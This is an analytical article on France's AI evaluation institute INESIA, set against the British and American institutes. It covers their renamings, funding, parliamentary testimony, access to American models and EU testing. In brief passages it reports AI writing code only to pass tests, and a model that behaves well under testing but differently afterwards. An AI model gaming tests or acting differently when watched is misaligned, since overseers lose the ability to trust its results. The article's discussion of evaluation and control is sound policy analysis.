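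The group's old name no longer suited it after its British and American members had both removed "safety" from their own names. The new name describes a method without stating its purpose. The members could probably agree on it because governments that disagree about regulation, or about which dangers matter most, can still work out together how to test a model reliably and how to tell whether two laboratories' results are comparable. However, the name no longer commits them to preventing any particular harm. France had to adjust less than most members because INESIA's name already listed "evaluation" first.

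### Whether "security" narrowed the work

Critics in Britain saw the renaming as a retreat. UKAuthority, a public-sector news site, reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Birtwistle had also doubted the government's reasons for not signing the Paris statement. The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, was stronger, and also referred to an agreement with Anthropic about AI in public services that the government had announced the same day.

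Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle said that the work "won't change" and told Parliament that the new name better matched priorities the team had always had.

Both sides are partly right. Meyer's headline overstates the change, because his own article describes the institute's original aims as tackling weapons and loss of control, and both remained after February 2025. But Hogarth's version leaves out societal impacts, which DSIT had named as one of four evaluation areas. The 2023 plan covered harms such as a biased system refusing someone a loan, and under the 2025 announcement that work moved to other programmes. Whether that was a loss depends on how well those programmes handled it, and on whether an institute with about 100 technical staff could have done everything in the original plan.

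The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, worried instead that closer ties to defence could encourage the military to adopt unreliable technology. It saw the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, and argued that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that can themselves threaten national security. Kyle described the laboratory's role as helping to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI, which is testing, but his description leaves it largely unclear what the defence ministry will do with the results.

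There is less doubt that priorities changed in the US, because Lutnick said so. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, called the renaming a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. That description fits the new duties on foreign regulation and standards, but it fits the testing less well, since CAISI kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons on its list, and the old institute had also worked on biological risks.

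The changes of 2025 are often described as a move "from safety to security", which fits the UK better than the US. The UK institute stopped working on bias, strengthened its ties to the police and defence parts of government, and continued to study loss of control. The US institute kept a security programme but tied it to a policy of promoting American AI and resisting regulation, and its new name contains neither "safety" nor "security".

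## What INESIA has done since, and how observers judge it

INESIA issued its first publications on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after the French government announced the institute. UK AISI had published its Zero Energy results six days earlier. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) says that France is far behind the United States and China in creating AI models and is trying to gain influence in AI security by promoting INESIA's expertise.

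INESIA's members often worked under their own names, which makes it hard to tell what the institute adds. ANSSI, for example, published its own opinion on what AI's recent advances in mathematics mean for cryptography. The international network's joint tests also reveal little about INESIA's contribution, since France was contributing to them before INESIA existed.

### What two members say about the work

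In April 2026, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy chief executive for science, told the French parliament's science and technology office that evaluating models and their security was still a very open subject, and that it was now INESIA's responsibility. He said that AI models came with few guarantees and that researchers had made little progress on this for statistical AI, the kind behind chatbots. For AI to be useful beyond social networks, advertising and image generation, he said, its makers would have to offer guarantees and measure how uncertain a model's answers are, and "we are very far from that" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026).

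Four weeks later, Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, testified under oath to a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence. Asked whether code written by AI would be less secure, he said the main risk comes when AI gradually replaces conventional software, either by writing the code or by making decisions itself (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He said no existing method can give such systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software, and called this problem a priority of INESIA's work.

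AI evaluation is much less developed than ANSSI's evaluation of cloud computing. A cloud provider seeking the agency's SecNumCloud qualification faces 1,200 checks, some technical and some about its ownership and governance. Strubel said that AI evaluation is still imperfect and that nobody has mastered AI certification.

He also said that when a model behaves abnormally, investigators often cannot tell whether someone attacked it, which in English would be a security incident, or it malfunctioned, which would be a safety incident. This matters for the word "sécurité" in INESIA's name, because an institute that dealt only with attacks would often not know which incidents it was responsible for.

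Both men described work that fits best under the mission on performance and dependability, although one of them runs a security agency. That counts against the idea that INESIA is a national security body despite its technical name. But the evidence is one-sided, because officials would be unlikely to discuss classified work at a public hearing. How INESIA divides its effort among its three missions remains unclear.

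### Inria's 13.5 million euro programme

Inria has started a 13.5-million-euro research programme on the same problem, to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from the French research information service LaLIST, links to Inria's announcement of 22 September. Gerbeau had told parliament in April that the programme had just begun, so Inria seems to have announced it some months after it started.

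The programme belongs to Inria, not INESIA. Inria runs it as France's programme agency for digital research, and in that role also coordinates the research and higher education part of the national AI strategy. INESIA "contributes" to the programme, in Gerbeau's words. The two are easy to confuse because the programme's subtitle describes a scientific roadmap for "the evaluation and security of artificial intelligence", which matches INESIA's name almost word for word.

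The programme receives about one euro in every 4,000 of the France 2030 budget. UK AISI had £66 million for 2025/26 alone. The comparison is rough, since the French money is for a research programme while the British budget funds a whole institute.

Some French researchers doubt that testing can ever be enough. Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI in Bordeaux, told the same hearing that he trusts only what someone has proved. He said programmers know how to test code that people wrote, but AI may produce tangled code just to pass the tests, as first-year students do. He wanted formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.

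Gerbeau also favoured combining AI coding tools with proof assistants, the software that checks such proofs, and pointed out that French teams are strong in this field. Proofs could make AI-written code much safer, but they would help less with evaluating a chatbot, because nobody has precisely specified what a good answer is.

### Whether France can test American models

The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, asked Strubel whether ANSSI had been able to evaluate Mythos, the Anthropic model that was causing alarm over its ability to find and exploit software flaws. "We do not have access to Mythos," Strubel said. He advised caution because the agency was relying on indirect accounts.

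He concluded from those accounts that Mythos was a predictable milestone, and that other developers were already reaching similar levels. He said such a model could find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, but humans still had to carry out the complete attack, which meant understanding the target's network and linking the steps together.

UK AISI had direct evidence on that point, because Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on a small network that month. Strubel could still have answered that real networks are larger and have people defending them. By December, though, the Zero Energy results had made his judgement out of date.

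Like ANSSI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, judged Mythos from a distance. In April, its note *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) observed reactions to the model "ranging from panic to denial". It described Mythos's abilities in the conditional, which French writers use for claims they have not confirmed.

Strubel was speaking only for ANSSI, so another INESIA member may have had access, though ANSSI had the most obvious use for a model that finds security flaws. None of the three institutes can compel a company to hand over a model, but the British and American institutes had voluntary arrangements with leading developers. It is not clear whether INESIA has obtained a similar arrangement since April.

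France can inspect some American technology. S3NS, a cloud service that the French defence company Thales operates with Google's technology, holds the SecNumCloud qualification. Its French teams can read the source code and test every update. According to Strubel, operators of vital services that put critical systems in the cloud must use a qualified provider, which gives foreign suppliers a commercial reason to accept such terms.

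A similar qualification for AI could give American developers a reason to grant French testers access. The qualification would require certification methods that Strubel said do not exist yet, so INESIA's technical research may also be its best way to get that access.

Access might not last, either. Strubel warned the committee that a foreign government could use export controls to cut off digital services, and said this risk was not theoretical. He thought European developers might quickly match the best models at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which would reduce the problem. Open models might help too, although Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure, told the science office that developers seldom disclose training data, even for models they call open source.

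### The EU's own tests

The European Union has stronger legal tools. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) described the tests as part of the AI Act's enforceable framework. The source is a short item on a small French news site, so the details need some caution.

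If the report is right, Europe can examine the most important American models without France having to negotiate access. The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, while national authorities deal mainly with other AI systems. This is a decent argument for keeping INESIA small, because a French institute modelled on the British one would duplicate work that the EU is better placed to demand.

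The argument is weaker for tests before release. ENISA was examining Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic announced it in June. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, when the results could still influence the safeguards. ENISA's tests also might not cover biological weapons or loss of control, because it is a cybersecurity agency.

### AI at the defence council

President Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026. At these councils, the President, senior ministers and officials decide on defence and security. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, puts AI on a level with nuclear and space matters. The SGDSN, one of INESIA's two lead bodies, prepares defence councils, so it also helps shape how the President discusses AI.

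Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron then invited European researchers, practitioners and industrialists to a meeting on AI security at the Élysée on 9 November. Both events show that AI security had become a matter for the President himself, which probably gives the SGDSN more influence in its partnership with the economy ministry. They can't explain INESIA's design, because the government chose it earlier, in early 2025.

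Legislation was moving more slowly. Loupia noted that French companies' future security obligations depend on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. Sabine Thillaye, a centrist deputy, had said in May that the government was promising to finish work on the bill in July.

She was speaking at a hearing with the SGDSN director Agnès Romatet-Espagne on hybrid threats, hostile acts that stay below the threshold of open war. Romatet-Espagne listed thirteen fields in which they occur, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the use of law as a weapon, but not AI. When Thillaye asked what to expect by 2030, given the progress of AI, the director talked about Russia's use of proxies and the risk of several attacks at once, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026). She did not mention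 INESIA. Given the hearing's topic, this is only weak evidence that AI evaluation was not yet central to how the SGDSN presented its work.

### The coordinator and its critics

Little commentary compares INESIA directly with both the British and American institutes. Most of the available criticism concerns the French system around INESIA.

The Cour des comptes (2025), the state's audit court, reviewed the national AI strategy in November 2025. The government had launched the strategy's second phase, on which the state spent 1.1 billion euros, without evaluating it beforehand. The court found that the government had done little or nothing on several priorities, notably training and help for the sectors that AI would change most, and that the governance of AI policy was complex. INESIA, which has two lead bodies and four members, does not clearly simplify that governance.

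Romatet-Espagne gave parliament the best case for having the SGDSN in charge, although she was describing its general role. She said ministries trust the secretariat because it does not defend any one of them, and called it a "consensus factory". Once they agree on a recommendation, it names a lead ministry, sets deadlines and checks that the work gets done. Her deputy, Captain Yann Briand, added that the SGDSN can bring every ministry together and force them to find a solution. He said the foreign ministry tends to lead on hybrid threats in Britain, while the interior ministry seems to be taking that role in Germany.

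This is a good argument for a coordinator when four separate bodies have to work together, but it fits INESIA imperfectly. One of INESIA's members, ANSSI, belongs to the SGDSN, so the secretariat is neutral among ministries but not among the members. It also shares the lead with a department that pursues its own policy.

INESIA's funding is also hard to trace because it has no budget of its own. Senators Cadic and Vallet reported in *Un budget 2026 en hausse face aux cyberattaques et menaces hybrides* that the draft 2026 budget gave 431 million euros to the coordination of security and defence, 6% more than in 2025. The increase was meant to serve the goals of the national strategic review, and it is weak evidence of how much France spends on testing AI.

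### Independence from industry and from the security state

Strubel told the committee that there is good reason to separate evaluation from industrial policy, just as some officials look after the safety of both Airbus and Boeing aircraft while others support Airbus. ANSSI does not adjust its judgements to promote products, even French ones. INESIA's design is hard to reconcile with this separation, because the economy ministry's DGE helps to steer the evaluators and is also responsible for policy towards the companies whose products they may assess. Nothing suggests that the DGE has interfered with a result, but interference would have been less of a concern with the independent authority that Milo Rignell and the CSNP wanted.

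The best available precedent is ANSSI, which advises on France 2030 investments while still certifying products. Strubel said that industrial policy should serve cybersecurity and never the reverse. INESIA could adopt the same rule, but its published missions do not include it.

Another complaint concerns the SGDSN's control over research. France has about 1,500 restricted zones in laboratories and companies, which people need prior clearance to enter. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy, told Romatet-Espagne that the system was turning institutes such as Inria into "bunkers" and making the SGDSN almost a laboratory director. He cited a postdoctoral researcher in Bordeaux who was denied access without explanation, and said he suspected her environmental activism was the reason.

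Romatet-Espagne replied that the SGDSN does not have the means to handle every application, that people can appeal, and that only 2% are refused. The aim was to protect sensitive knowledge while preserving academic freedom. They were not discussing INESIA, but the dispute matters to it because AI evaluation needs people who can work with foreign colleagues and publish their methods, and INESIA finds many of its researchers at Inria.

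### Loss of control

French scientists do raise the risk of losing control of AI, which INESIA's missions leave out. Gerbeau told the science office that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, pose many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne Université and a member of the office's scientific council, said that people often present human control as the remedy for AI's errors, and asked whether such control would always be possible. He called work on both the *sûreté* and the *sécurité* of AI very important, while INESIA's name includes only *sécurité*.

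On a generous reading of INESIA's remit, research on dependability will cover some of this ground. Better guarantees about a model's behaviour would help whether the danger came from an attacker, a fault or the model itself, and Strubel's point about unexplained behaviour suggests that the same investigators would have to look into all three. But ordinary reliability tests measure how well a system does its job, and they could easily miss a model that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. UK AISI has separate research on control and autonomy to look for such problems.
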